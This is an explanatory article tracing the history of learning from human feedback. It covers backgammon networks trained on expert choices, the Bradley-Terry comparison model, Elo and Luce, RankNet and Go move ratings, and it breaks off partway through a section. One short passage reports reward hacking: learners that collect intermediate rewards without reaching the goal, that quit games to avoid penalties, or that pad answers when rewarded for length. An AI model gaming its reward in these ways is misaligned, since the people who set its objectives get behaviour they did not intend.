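# Early reinforcement learning from human feedback: backgammon programs, the Bradley-Terry model and learned rewards before 2010

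## Reward, reinforcement learning and the kinds of human judgement

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after acting. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces this number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements replace that rule, and chatbot developers now use the method to steer language models towards answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to a combination of ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control. From the late 1980s, before the method had this name, researchers trained programs on an expert's choices between backgammon moves, on demonstrations, on users' satisfaction ratings, and on live praise and blame.

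TD-Gammon, a famous backgammon program of those years, is a contrasting case because it used no human feedback. It learned from the results of games against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that it had greatly surpassed his earlier program, which had learned from human experts.

### The loop

A reinforcement learner repeatedly observes its situation, called the state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. In backgammon, the state is the position of the checkers together with the dice roll, the action is one of the legal moves, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it becomes the points won or lost. The policy is the learner's rule for picking an action in each state. It may specify a single action or assign a probability to each of several.

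The learner's aim is a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time, not just at the next step. If the rewards arrive in the order r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another of the same size counts for only about a third as much.

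A value function estimates this total in advance. One version takes a state and returns the total reward expected from there on under a given policy. Another takes a state and an action, and returns the total expected if the learner takes that action first and then follows the policy. Reward and value can differ greatly. A strong position in the middle of a backgammon game has zero reward but a high value, because it tends to lead to wins. A learner with a good value function for actions can play well just by taking the action with the highest value.

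Such a function is hard to get when the reward comes late. According to Tesauro, a normal game of backgammon between people takes some 50 to 60 moves. If the learner loses, it may have made one careless move early on and played soundly afterwards, or it may have played well throughout and had bad dice. Working out which earlier actions led to a result is called the credit assignment problem. In 1995, Tesauro named it as one of the reasons reinforcement learning had had so few practical successes.

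In temporal-difference learning, the learner repeatedly predicts the final outcome and corrects each prediction towards the one it makes a step later, without waiting for the outcome itself. A textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrates this with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting the trip to take 30 minutes. It is raining by the time she reaches her car, so she raises her forecast for the whole trip to 40. The highway is clear, and she lowers the forecast to 35 at the exit. Then she gets stuck behind a slow truck on a narrow road and raises it to 40 again. At the corner of her own street her forecast is 43, and the trip takes 43 minutes.

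A driver who learns only from final outcomes must get home before she can correct her forecasts towards the actual 43 minutes. With temporal-difference learning, her forecast from the highway exit moves up from 35 towards 40 while she is still behind the truck. Her forecast from the car moves down from 40 towards 35, even though the trip turned out longer than either. That correction is in the wrong direction for this one evening, but over many evenings the forecast at the exit comes to include the average delay from slow trucks, and the forecast at the car follows it. In a game, the learner predicts who will win. When its estimate drops sharply from one position to the next, it immediately lowers its estimate for the earlier position, so the correction falls close to the move or dice roll that caused the drop.

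Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for every example. A supervised backgammon program learns from positions paired with the moves an expert would make. A reinforcement learner receives only a numerical reward for the move it made, so it has to try other moves to learn whether they would have brought a higher reward.

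### Why a conversation is harder than a game

The reward for a game is easy to write down because the rules determine who has won, and a few lines of code can read the result off the final board. According to Tesauro, board games had long appealed to researchers partly because the measure of performance is clear-cut and a computer can easily simulate the board and the rules.

Nobody can write a reward function for a conversation in a few lines. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book, Lambert describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote rhyming poems about a cheerful fish circling its bowl, and he invites the reader to say which is better. Unlike a question about who is president of the United States, this one has no right answer, and sensible readers may well disagree.

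The difficulty does not apply to everything that people do with language. In *Preference Data*, Lambert changes the request so that every sentence of the goldfish poem must start with the letter g. A program can check that requirement, though it still can't check whether the poem is good.

A designer can instead reward something measurable that usually goes along with quality, such as length or politeness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this tends to lead to reward hacking, in which a learner maximises the reward it actually gets even when that differs from what the designer intended. Its examples include programs that kept collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and programs that quit a game early to escape penalties. A chatbot rewarded for the length of its answers would presumably make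 them longer than necessary.

Asking people instead avoids having to write the rule, but their judgements fit poorly with reinforcement learning theory. In the theory, a reward is a function, so the same action in the same state should earn the same number. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift, and may shift during a single long session of judging examples, while the usual methods treat each judgement as independent of the last. Collecting more judgements does not by itself close this gap between the theory and its use on human judgement.

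### Four ways of passing on a judgement

Demonstrations require the most from the person, who has to perform the task, preferably well. In return, the learner gets an action for every situation that came up along the way. It can copy these actions by supervised learning, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from them, on the assumption that the behaviour is good. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with inverse reinforcement learning. Observed behaviour is generally consistent with more than one reward function, and a learner that starts from demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrator. People also often fail to demonstrate what they would want from a machine, as when someone who brakes late may still want a car that brakes early.

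A person can give an absolute score without being able to perform the task. They rate one piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 5, and the learner gets a magnitude that it can use more or less directly as a reward. Rating consistently is hard because nothing in the task fixes what a 4 means, and the same rater may use it differently a week later. The credit assignment problem also returns if the score covers a long stretch of behaviour. If a caller gives a ten-minute telephone dialogue 2 out of 5, her score doesn't show which question annoyed her. Rating every turn would make learning easier, but few people would put up with it for long.

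In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find this easier than rating. It is also easier than demonstrating, and Lambert lists among the core intuitions behind such data that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Each judgement gives the learner at most one bit of information and does not show how much better the winner was. The winner may not be correct either, since both answers may be wrong. To turn many such choices into a number that can serve as a reward, researchers need a statistical model, most often the Bradley-Terry model. Each choice is cheap, but researchers need a lot of them, and Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, as one of the smaller ones.

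With live reward and punishment, a trainer watches the learner act and responds on the spot, for instance by pressing a button or typing a word of praise. Because the response comes soon after the action, the learner has fewer candidates to consider when it assigns credit, although people take a moment to react and the learner may have moved on by then. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as mostly impractical as a full substitute for a reward function, because someone has to be there throughout, the learner has to wait for them, and the numbers have to be consistent. The reward can also be ambiguous. A trainer who presses "good" may be approving of the last movement or of where the whole attempt is heading, and a learner that mistakes one for the other will learn something the trainer did not intend. Scores and live rewards are both evaluative feedback, which is a person's judgement of something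 the learner did.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared learning from ranked preferences with imitation and with binary discrimination, in which a model learns to sort outputs into good and bad. They tested large language models. Ranked preferences did much better than imitation, and often improved more as the models grew. Binary discrimination did about as well as imitation. These results are a good reason to prefer rankings for training chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about the small programs of the 1990s, whose designers often had one expert or a few dozen users to draw on and could not rely on scale.

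### RLHF in three steps

RLHF now usually begins with people judging samples of the learner's behaviour, mostly by comparing two at a time. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each behaviour, so that the behaviours people preferred tend to get higher numbers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward. Before any of this, language models often go through supervised training on answers that people wrote, so demonstrations are also part of the process.

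The learner could in principle take its rewards directly from people, but Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons for using a reward model instead. The reward model can score behaviour that no person has looked at, so fewer human judgements are needed. The learner does not have to wait for people to respond. Developers can also test the reward model on its own before using it to train a policy.

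As the survey also notes, developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it as a target to maximise, and a model that fits the comparisons well may still lead to a poor policy. Training also changes the policy, which may start to produce behaviour unlike anything the judges saw, so developers often repeat the steps. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both their preference models and their policies about once a week with fresh human judgements.

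### A recent name for older work

The term RLHF is only a few years old, so applying it to work from the 1990s is hindsight. A survey by Kaufmann and colleagues traces the modern form of the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Two groups introduced that approach independently in 2011. RLHF came later as an alternative name, for which the survey cites papers from 2021 and 2022, including Askell and colleagues. Even the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which later authors often cite as the founding work of RLHF, used the older term.

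How much of the early work counts as RLHF depends on how broadly the term is defined. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a broad definition, under which RLHF is any approach where human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learner, though they acknowledge that usage varies and that this is their own reading. A program that learned from its users' live rewards in 2001 would qualify. Their survey is narrower and concentrates on systems that learn a reward model, have no other source of information about the goal, and do not need a person constantly available. This leaves out most programs that learned directly from a trainer's rewards, and all pure learning from demonstrations. A backgammon network that learned only to reproduce an expert's choices meets neither the broad definition nor the survey's criteria, because it involved human judgement but no reinforcement learning.

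## The Bradley-Terry model: from comparisons to scores

To turn pairwise comparisons into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of item i beating item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a poem with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons against a poem with strength 1. Researchers see only which poem won each comparison, so they estimate the strengths by finding the values that make those results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard framework for reward models.

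### Handwriting, chess and taste tests

The idea of a hidden scale behind people's comparisons comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that a judge who compares the same two samples twice may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone supposed that the impression a sample makes varies around a typical value in a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The judge will almost never pick the worse sample if the two are far apart on the scale, but will often pick it if they are close, so a researcher can estimate the distance between them from how often each is picked.

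Thurstone set out five versions of his law, each with more simplifying assumptions than the last. In the simplest, Case V, all samples scatter equally and the two impressions are independent of each other. The difference between two such impressions scatters √2 times as widely as either one, which gives

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and x₁₂ is the share of judgements that sample 1 won, converted into standard deviations of the bell curve. A sample that wins 7 comparisons out of 10 has an x of 0.52 and is 0.74 units above the other sample. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

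Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician known mostly for set theory, derived the Bradley-Terry formula while working on how to rank chess players. In the tournaments of his day, every player met every other the same number of times, usually twice, and organisers ranked them by games won, as he explains in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), the English version of his paper. Counting wins is unfair when the schedule is uneven, because three wins over beginners then count as much as three wins over masters. Zermelo instead gave each player a strength and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable.

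Zermelo's paper came out in 1928, in a journal volume dated 1929, and hardly anyone noticed it. In his *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, in the second volume of Zermelo's *Collected Works* (2013), the statistician Mark Glickman describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. The researchers who revived it in the 1950s did not cite Zermelo, and neither did Arpad Elo, whose chess ratings are based on the same model. American chess adopted Elo's system in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation followed in the early 1970s. According to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), statisticians in general learned of Zermelo's paper only in the mid-1960s.

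Bradley and Terry were working on how to compare the taste of foods. A taster can tell which of two samples she likes better, but flavour has no natural unit of measurement. In September 1952, under a contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics, Bradley presented *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation* to a joint meeting of biometricians and horticulturalists at Cornell, where he complained about how long new statistical methods took to reach the people who could apply them. Agresti (1992) also introduced the model with a tasting example, in which wine-tasters compare brands of chardonnay two at a time.

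The psychologist Duncan Luce took up a more general question in 1959, namely how a person's choices should change when the set of options changes. His rule gives each option a chance equal to its own strength divided by the total strength of everything on offer:

P(i from the set) = pᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all options in the set)

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains that Luce derived the rule from an axiom about an option i that belongs to both a large set and a smaller set inside it. The chance that i wins in the large set must equal the chance that the winner comes from the smaller set, multiplied by the chance that i would win if only the smaller set were on offer. The ratio between two options' chances therefore stays the same whatever else is available. The rule also extends to full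 rankings, with the judge picking a winner, then a winner among the rest, and so on to last place.

### Scores, odds and the best fit

Most later work uses the logarithm of the strength, s = ln p, and calls it the score. The formula then becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the difference is the logarithm of the odds. Elo's chess ratings are these scores in other units, with 400 points standing for odds of ten to one. Thurstone's Case V has the bell curve where this formula has the logistic curve, and the two shapes are so alike that ordinary amounts of data seldom distinguish them.

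The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Doubling every strength also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which researchers fix by convention, for example by setting one item's score to zero or making the strengths add up to 1. In a reward model, a score of 2.3 shows only that an answer is rated better than one with a lower score, such as 1.1. If every answer in the comparisons was poor, the one scoring 2.3 may just be the least poor of them.

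To find the strengths, suppose that i beat j wᵢⱼ times and that the comparisons are independent. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [ln pᵢ − ln(pᵢ + pⱼ)]

and the best fit is the set of strengths that makes ℓ as large as possible. If comparisons link all the items, ℓ has at most one peak once the constant is settled, so a method that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower one.

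A finite best fit may not exist, though. Hunter gives the condition for one, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item from the other. If no items were compared across the two groups, their scores can't be placed on a common scale. If one group won every comparison with the other, raising all its strengths always improves the fit, so the scores grow without limit. A single undefeated item can cause this. Hunter found the reverse in results from the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car racing series, where four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered. He removed them before fitting the other 83.

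### A fit by hand

Suppose judges compare three poems, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 8 times. A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5.

At the peak of ℓ its slope in each strength is zero. Setting the slope for item i to zero gives

winsᵢ / pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times judges compared i with j. The unknown strengths appear on both sides, so there is no direct solution. But one can put the current estimates into the right-hand side, solve for the pᵢ on the left, and repeat:

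new pᵢ = winsᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

Every strength starts at 1. Each sum is then 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, and the first round gives 15/10 = 1.5 for A, 10/10 = 1.0 for B and 5/10 = 0.5 for C. In the second round, the sum for A is 10/(1.5 + 1.0) + 10/(1.5 + 0.5) = 4 + 5 = 9, so A rises to 15/9, or about 1.67. B and C fall to about 0.94 and 0.43.

| Round | A | B | C | Ratio A : B : C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
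| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.0 : 2.0 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 3.9 : 2.2 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.2 : 2.2 : 1 |
| Limit | | | | 4.5 : 2.1 : 1 |

With C's score set to zero, the final scores are about 0.76 for B and 1.51 for A. In Elo's units, A is about 263 points above C. The observed results are about 35 times as probable under these scores as they would be if all three poems were equally good.

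The fitted strengths predict that A beats B 6.8 times in ten, B beats C 6.8 times, and A beats C 8.2 times. Each poem's predicted total matches its actual total, which is 15 wins for A. The individual pairs do not match exactly, because the model multiplies odds along a chain. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C would imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or about 8.4 wins in ten. A won only 8, so the fit shifts all three predictions a little. With ten comparisons per pair, a gap this small could easily be chance.

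Counting wins would have put the poems in the same order, since the judges compared every pair equally often. The two methods can disagree when some pairs are compared more often than others. Hunter fitted the ranking version of the model to the NASCAR results, and a driver who had entered one race and finished 14th got a higher score (2.23) than one who had entered all 36 with an average place of about 12 (2.08). The scores depend on whom each driver finished ahead of. The one-race driver's score is less certain, with a standard error of 1.47 against 1.05, but a reward model normally passes on only the score, without its standard error.

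### From a table of strengths to a function

The update rule in the worked example is Zermelo's. Hunter showed that it belongs to a family of methods he called MM, for minorization-maximization. Each round replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and lies below it everywhere else, then moves to the simpler function's maximum. This can't reduce the likelihood, because the log-likelihood is never lower than the simpler function. Hunter used this method to derive fitting algorithms for several extensions of the model, which allow for ties, home advantage, or rankings of many competitors. On the NASCAR data, his method converged in 26 rounds and took about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. A standard alternative, a modified form of Newton's method, needed only 10 rounds but 14.45 million operations, mostly because each round involved inverting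 a large matrix. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) gave a less favorable assessment, putting the method's rate of convergence at essentially that of plain gradient descent.

Machine learning researchers were by then using the model for problems without human judges. In 1998, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani used it to classify objects into one of many classes with classifiers that could each distinguish only two. They treated the classes as competitors and the classifiers' outputs as match results, then fitted a strength for each class that served as its probability. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* builds on this work.

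These methods produce a table with one strength per item. A table works for chess players, who play repeatedly, but it can't score a poem that nobody has compared with anything. Scoring new items requires a function of their features. *Learning to Rank Using Gradient Descent* (2005), by Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft, describes such a function for web search. The function, called RankNet, is a neural network that takes in features of a search query and a web page and returns a score. In training, the researchers ran two pages for the same query through the same network and put the difference between the scores into the logistic formula to get the probability that the first page should rank higher. They then adjusted the network to make the known ordering more probable. The adjustment for each pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the network already gave to the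 correct order, so it is largest for pairs in the wrong order and shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches one.

Once trained, the network scores each page separately, including pages outside the training data, and the search engine only has to sort the pages by score. Some of the data came from a commercial search engine, where the pairs were derived from relevance grades that people had given to individual pages. Tesauro had already trained a backgammon network on pairs of moves in the late 1980s, and reward models for chatbots now have the same structure, with a language model in place of the small network.

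In the same year, Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published a different solution in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar items tend to have similar scores. Each comparison makes some of these functions more plausible and others less so. Chu and Ghahramani related scores to choices with Thurstone's bell curve, including his factor of √2. Their method returns a range of plausible scores for each item, whereas RankNet returns one number. The range is wide for an item unlike anything that people have compared, which also shows where another comparison would help most. The drawback is that computation time in the basic method grows with the cube of the number of items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as long. That is tolerable for a few hundred items but impractical for the hundreds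 of thousands of answers that a chatbot developer may have.

### Ratings for moves in Go

In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), Rémi Coulom applied the model to Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Good players recognise many local patterns that usually call for a certain reply, and Coulom wanted to learn the value of these patterns from records of people's games. He treated each recorded move as the winner of a contest against all the other legal moves. This is Luce's rule with a couple of hundred options, and it turns ordinary game records into comparisons without asking anyone for judgments.

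Most positions never come up twice, so a whole move is too specific to have its own rating. Coulom therefore treated each move as a team of features, such as its distance from the previous move, whether it saves stones that the opponent could take next turn, and the arrangement of stones around it. The team's strength is the product of its members' strengths. In his example, a move rescues threatened stones (11.37), lies on the second line from the edge (1.49), is close to each of the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08), and falls on disputed ground (1.41), which gives it a strength of about 209. The feature for exposing one's own stones to capture has a strength of only 0.06, which makes a move much less likely.

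Coulom trained the model on 652 games by strong players on an internet server, with 131,939 moves. Some features always won or always lost in so little data, which would have made their strengths infinite or zero. He prevented this by giving every feature one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent of strength 1. The fit took about an hour. On 551 games from the following month, the highest-rated move matched the player's actual move 34.9% of the time. The model gave the actual move an average probability of about 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 243 for a blind guess.

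Coulom called this the best rate in the academic literature, but pointed out that other researchers had tested on different games. The main rival system, described by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, had learned from 181,000 games and some 12 million shapes, compared with Coulom's 16,780 shapes. Its predictions were much better than his in the opening and much worse in the middle of the game, which he thought was because it had memorised standard openings. Wistuba (2012) considered the published rates so hard to compare that the methods had to be rerun on the same games and patterns.

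Predicting a strong player's moves turned out to be very different from playing well. According to Coulom, a program that always picks the highest-rated move is "a terribly weak Go player", because it plays some good-looking moves and then blunders. The ratings were much more useful in Crazy Stone, his program that judges a position by playing out thousands of semi-random games from it. Crazy Stone used them to make the moves in those games more sensible and to limit its search to the most promising moves, adding others gradually. The table gives the share of games that Crazy Stone won against GNU Go, an established program.

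| Board | No patterns | Patterns in random games | Patterns also limit the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 (170 games each) | 38.2% | 68.2% | 90.6% |
| 19×19 (192 games each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |

On the full-size board, Coulom's program won no games when only its random games were improved. It did better when it also used human choices to decide which moves to examine, while still picking the best move from the simulated results. With four times as much thinking time, its win rate rose to 57.1%. The ratings therefore worked well as a guide for a program that had another way to judge who was winning. A chatbot developer uses the scores as the goal, with no final board to check them against, so errors in them matter more.

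### What the model assumes

Coulom listed reasons to doubt the model. One is that it places all strengths on a single line, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If each pair is compared 10 times and the usual winner wins 7, every item wins 10 of its 20 comparisons. The fitted strengths are then equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, rather than 70% for the usual winner.

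Individual people can choose in circles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered participants a series of gambles, each with a slightly bigger prize and a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before. Several people kept choosing the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but chose the better chance when comparing the first with the last. Tversky had selected both the gambles and the participants to bring this out, so his experiment shows that such circles exist, but not that they are common.

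Circles can also arise when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank three poems A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively. Two thirds of the readers prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If a researcher pools their judgements, as developers of reward models generally do, all three poems get the same score. Thurstone foresaw this kind of trouble and thought it safe to treat many judges as one only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a sample.

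Pooling loses information even without a circle. If 60 readers out of 100 always prefer poem A and the other 40 always prefer B, A scores about 0.4 higher than B. The gap would be the same if all 100 readers were nearly indifferent and each picked A 60% of the time. In the first case, a chatbot trained to write like A will disappoint two readers in five, but the scores don't show this. One remedy is to fit separate scores for different groups of people, which requires knowing who judged what and having enough comparisons from each group.

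Lambert adds that a reward model at best reduces many dimensions of preference to one number, and that even the way options appear on a screen affects which one people prefer. The Bradley-Terry model can account for some of these effects. Hunter describes an extension for home advantage that multiplies the home side's strength by a constant, and the same constant could represent a tendency to pick whichever answer appears first. Other extensions handle ties. Such additions can correct only for biases that researchers have identified and recorded.

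Luce's assumption that other options don't matter has a well-known counterexample. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. Luce's rule treats the blue bus as a third option, so the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the commuter would still drive half the time. Coulom's Go model has the same weakness, since two moves that rescue the same stones are near-duplicates, and each should mostly reduce the other's chance of being played.

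Pairwise comparisons have this problem too, even though a judge never sees more than two options, because the model assumes that odds multiply, and similar items break that assumption. Suppose a reader is torn between two very different poems and picks each half the time. She prefers the first poem to a copy of it with one misspelt word 19 times out of 20. The model then predicts that she will also prefer the second poem to the misspelt copy 19 times out of 20. But if one misspelling hardly matters to her next to the difference between the poems, she should still pick each about half the time.

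Thurstone's original law deals with this by including the correlation between the impressions that two items make. The reader's opinions of the two copies of the poem rise and fall together, so even a tiny difference between them decides nearly every comparison, while the same difference has little effect on a comparison with an unrelated poem. Thurstone could not use the full law, because a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than equations. He assumed one value for all pairs, and later assumed it was zero. The Bradley-Terry model makes a comparable simplification for the same practical reason.

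### Do reward models need it?

Recent criticism focuses more on what reward models learn from comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a choice between two answers does not by itself show which qualities decided it. If the preferred answers in a data set tend to be detailed and polite, a Bradley-Terry reward model may learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. The paper also argues that such models pick up surface patterns because they score answers without reasoning first.

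The first objection is sound, but it concerns the data more than the formula. The choices don't record the judges' reasons, so any method that learns from them alone has to infer those reasons, whatever curve it uses. Asking judges to explain their choices would help, but it would make each judgement slower. The second objection is about the network that computes the score, and the formula allows that network to reason before giving one.

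*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) gives a theoretical justification for using the Bradley-Terry model with neural networks, then argues that developers could do without it. On this view, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any function that rises whenever the true reward rises is enough, and the Bradley-Terry model is one of several ways to get one. Sun compared different approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups, with six language models and two data sets, while varying the number of comparisons, their quality and the choice of pairs. If the argument is right, most of the objections about exact probabilities matter little, because a model can be wrong about how often A beats B and still be right that A is better.

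That is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less clearly enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, because an average depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. In the worked example, A scores 1.51, B scores 0.76 and C scores 0. A policy that always writes B averages 0.76, and so does one that writes A half the time and C the other half. If the strengths of 4.5, 2.1 and 1 are used as rewards instead, the order is the same, but the policy that mixes A and C averages about 2.8, while the one that always writes B gets 2.1. A learner that could always write A would do best under either set of rewards, but real learners often can't, and developers also usually penalise a policy for moving too far from where it started.

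The Bradley-Terry model sets the gap between two scores by how consistently judges choose one item over the other, which may not match how much they care about the difference. If two poems differ only by a one-letter misspelling, nearly everyone will pick the correct version, so the model puts a wide gap between them even if judges care little about the error.

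## Backgammon networks trained on an expert's choices

Arthur Samuel's checkers program rated a position by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares a side could move to. In 1959 the program could follow masters' recorded games and report how far it agreed with them, but Samuel did not yet use their moves to teach it, as he did by 1967. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes putting about 250,000 positions from master play on magnetic tape. For each feature, the program counted the rejected moves with a lower value than the master's move (L) and those with a higher one (H), and used (L − H) / (L + H) as the weight. A feature that was always higher for the master's move got a weight of 1, and one unrelated to his choices got about 0. Samuel applied much the same formula to the program's overall ratings and got 0.26, meaning the program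 rated the master's move above about 63% of the alternatives. A more elaborate version, which looked up combinations of features in tables, reached 0.48, or 74%. Samuel knew that the master's move was not always the only good one, but he expected the weights to be right given enough games.

### Moves scored from −100 to +100

In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro built a backgammon network with Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University. It needed an expert to say how good a move was, which Samuel's masters never had to do. They explain in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* that they chose the game because it depends more on judgement than on calculation. Each turn has over 400 continuations when all the possible dice rolls are counted, so looking far ahead is impractical.

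A separate routine listed the legal moves, so the network did not have to learn the rules. The network scored each move, and the program played the one with the highest score. The network took in 459 numbers that described the board before and after the move, including some hand-designed features such as the chance that the opponent would hit an exposed checker. These numbers fed into one or two layers of hidden units, which combine inputs so that the same feature can count differently in different positions. The researchers trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

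*A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) describes a network trained on 3,202 positions, with Tesauro, a strong player, as the expert. About 1,250 positions came from textbooks and 1,000 from games in which Tesauro played both sides. Another 800 were positions that the network had handled badly, against him or against itself, and he made up about 150 more to correct particular mistakes. He scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. In one example, White has rolled a 6 and a 5 and has seven legal moves. Tesauro marked one as the best possible, one as moderately strong and one as a horrible blunder, and did not score the other four.

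Most of the moves in the data had no score because there were too many to score by hand. But the network needed examples of bad moves, or it would have learned to score every move highly. The researchers skipped an unscored move 75% of the time (92% when both dice showed the same number) and otherwise gave it a random score between −65 and +35, reasoning that a move the expert had passed over was more likely to be bad than good. Their best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while a network trained without the random scores won 45%. Removing the hand-designed features instead lowered the win rate to 41%.

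Tesauro also played a 20-game match against one of the networks and lost 11 to 9. He and Sejnowski attributed the result to luck. The network made at least one potentially fatal mistake, comparable to losing a piece in chess, in nine games, yet it won five of those nine. They expected it to win 35 to 40% of its games against an expert over a longer series.

One of the network's mistakes came in a late position where White is well behind. White can either hit an exposed black checker, sending it back to the start, or strengthen his own home area. He should hit, because he is unlikely to get another chance and will almost certainly lose if he never hits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit at 0.95 and the other move at 0.98. Adding this position to the training data with a large negative score for the wrong move did not help, because moves of that kind had very high scores in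 so many other examples. The researchers needed about 20 hand-made examples of the same dilemma to correct the fault.

The form of the scores was part of the problem. A move's score depended on the alternatives. For example, strengthening the home area is often the best move when there is nothing to hit, but a poor one when there is. The network received one move at a time, so it could not compare that move with the others.

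### Asking only which move is better

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), Tesauro stopped asking experts to score moves. He argued that an expert would need enormous amounts of time to score every move in every position, including bad moves nobody would consider. He also thought that scoring didn't match how experts think. A player choosing a move compares the top few candidates and doesn't assign each a number on a fixed scale. The most natural record is therefore one made as the expert plays, listing the available moves and the one he picked.

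From a record of an expert's moves, a program can infer that each chosen move is better than every other legal move in that position. A position with 20 legal moves gives 19 comparisons, and the expert only has to play. Because the comparisons include many bad moves, programmers don't need to invent scores for them.

Comparisons also simplify the network's input. All the legal moves start from the same position, so the network needs only the two resulting boards. In the example with the exposed checker, the board after the hit is better for White than the board after the quieter move, whatever other moves White has. The training data no longer contain a score that changes with the alternatives.

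The drawback was slower training. Tesauro had to present about 40 comparisons for each position, presumably because he showed each pair in both orders. The older method used only three or four moves per position. He had to develop several programming tricks to speed up the simulation.

### Two mirrored half-networks

After training, a program can choose among 20 moves by going down the list and keeping the winner of each comparison. This works only if the comparisons are consistent, and those made by an ordinary network that takes in two boards may not be. The network might rank board a above board b when a is on the left, then rank b above a when they swap places. It might also rank a above b, b above c and c above a, in which case the chosen move would depend on the order of the list.

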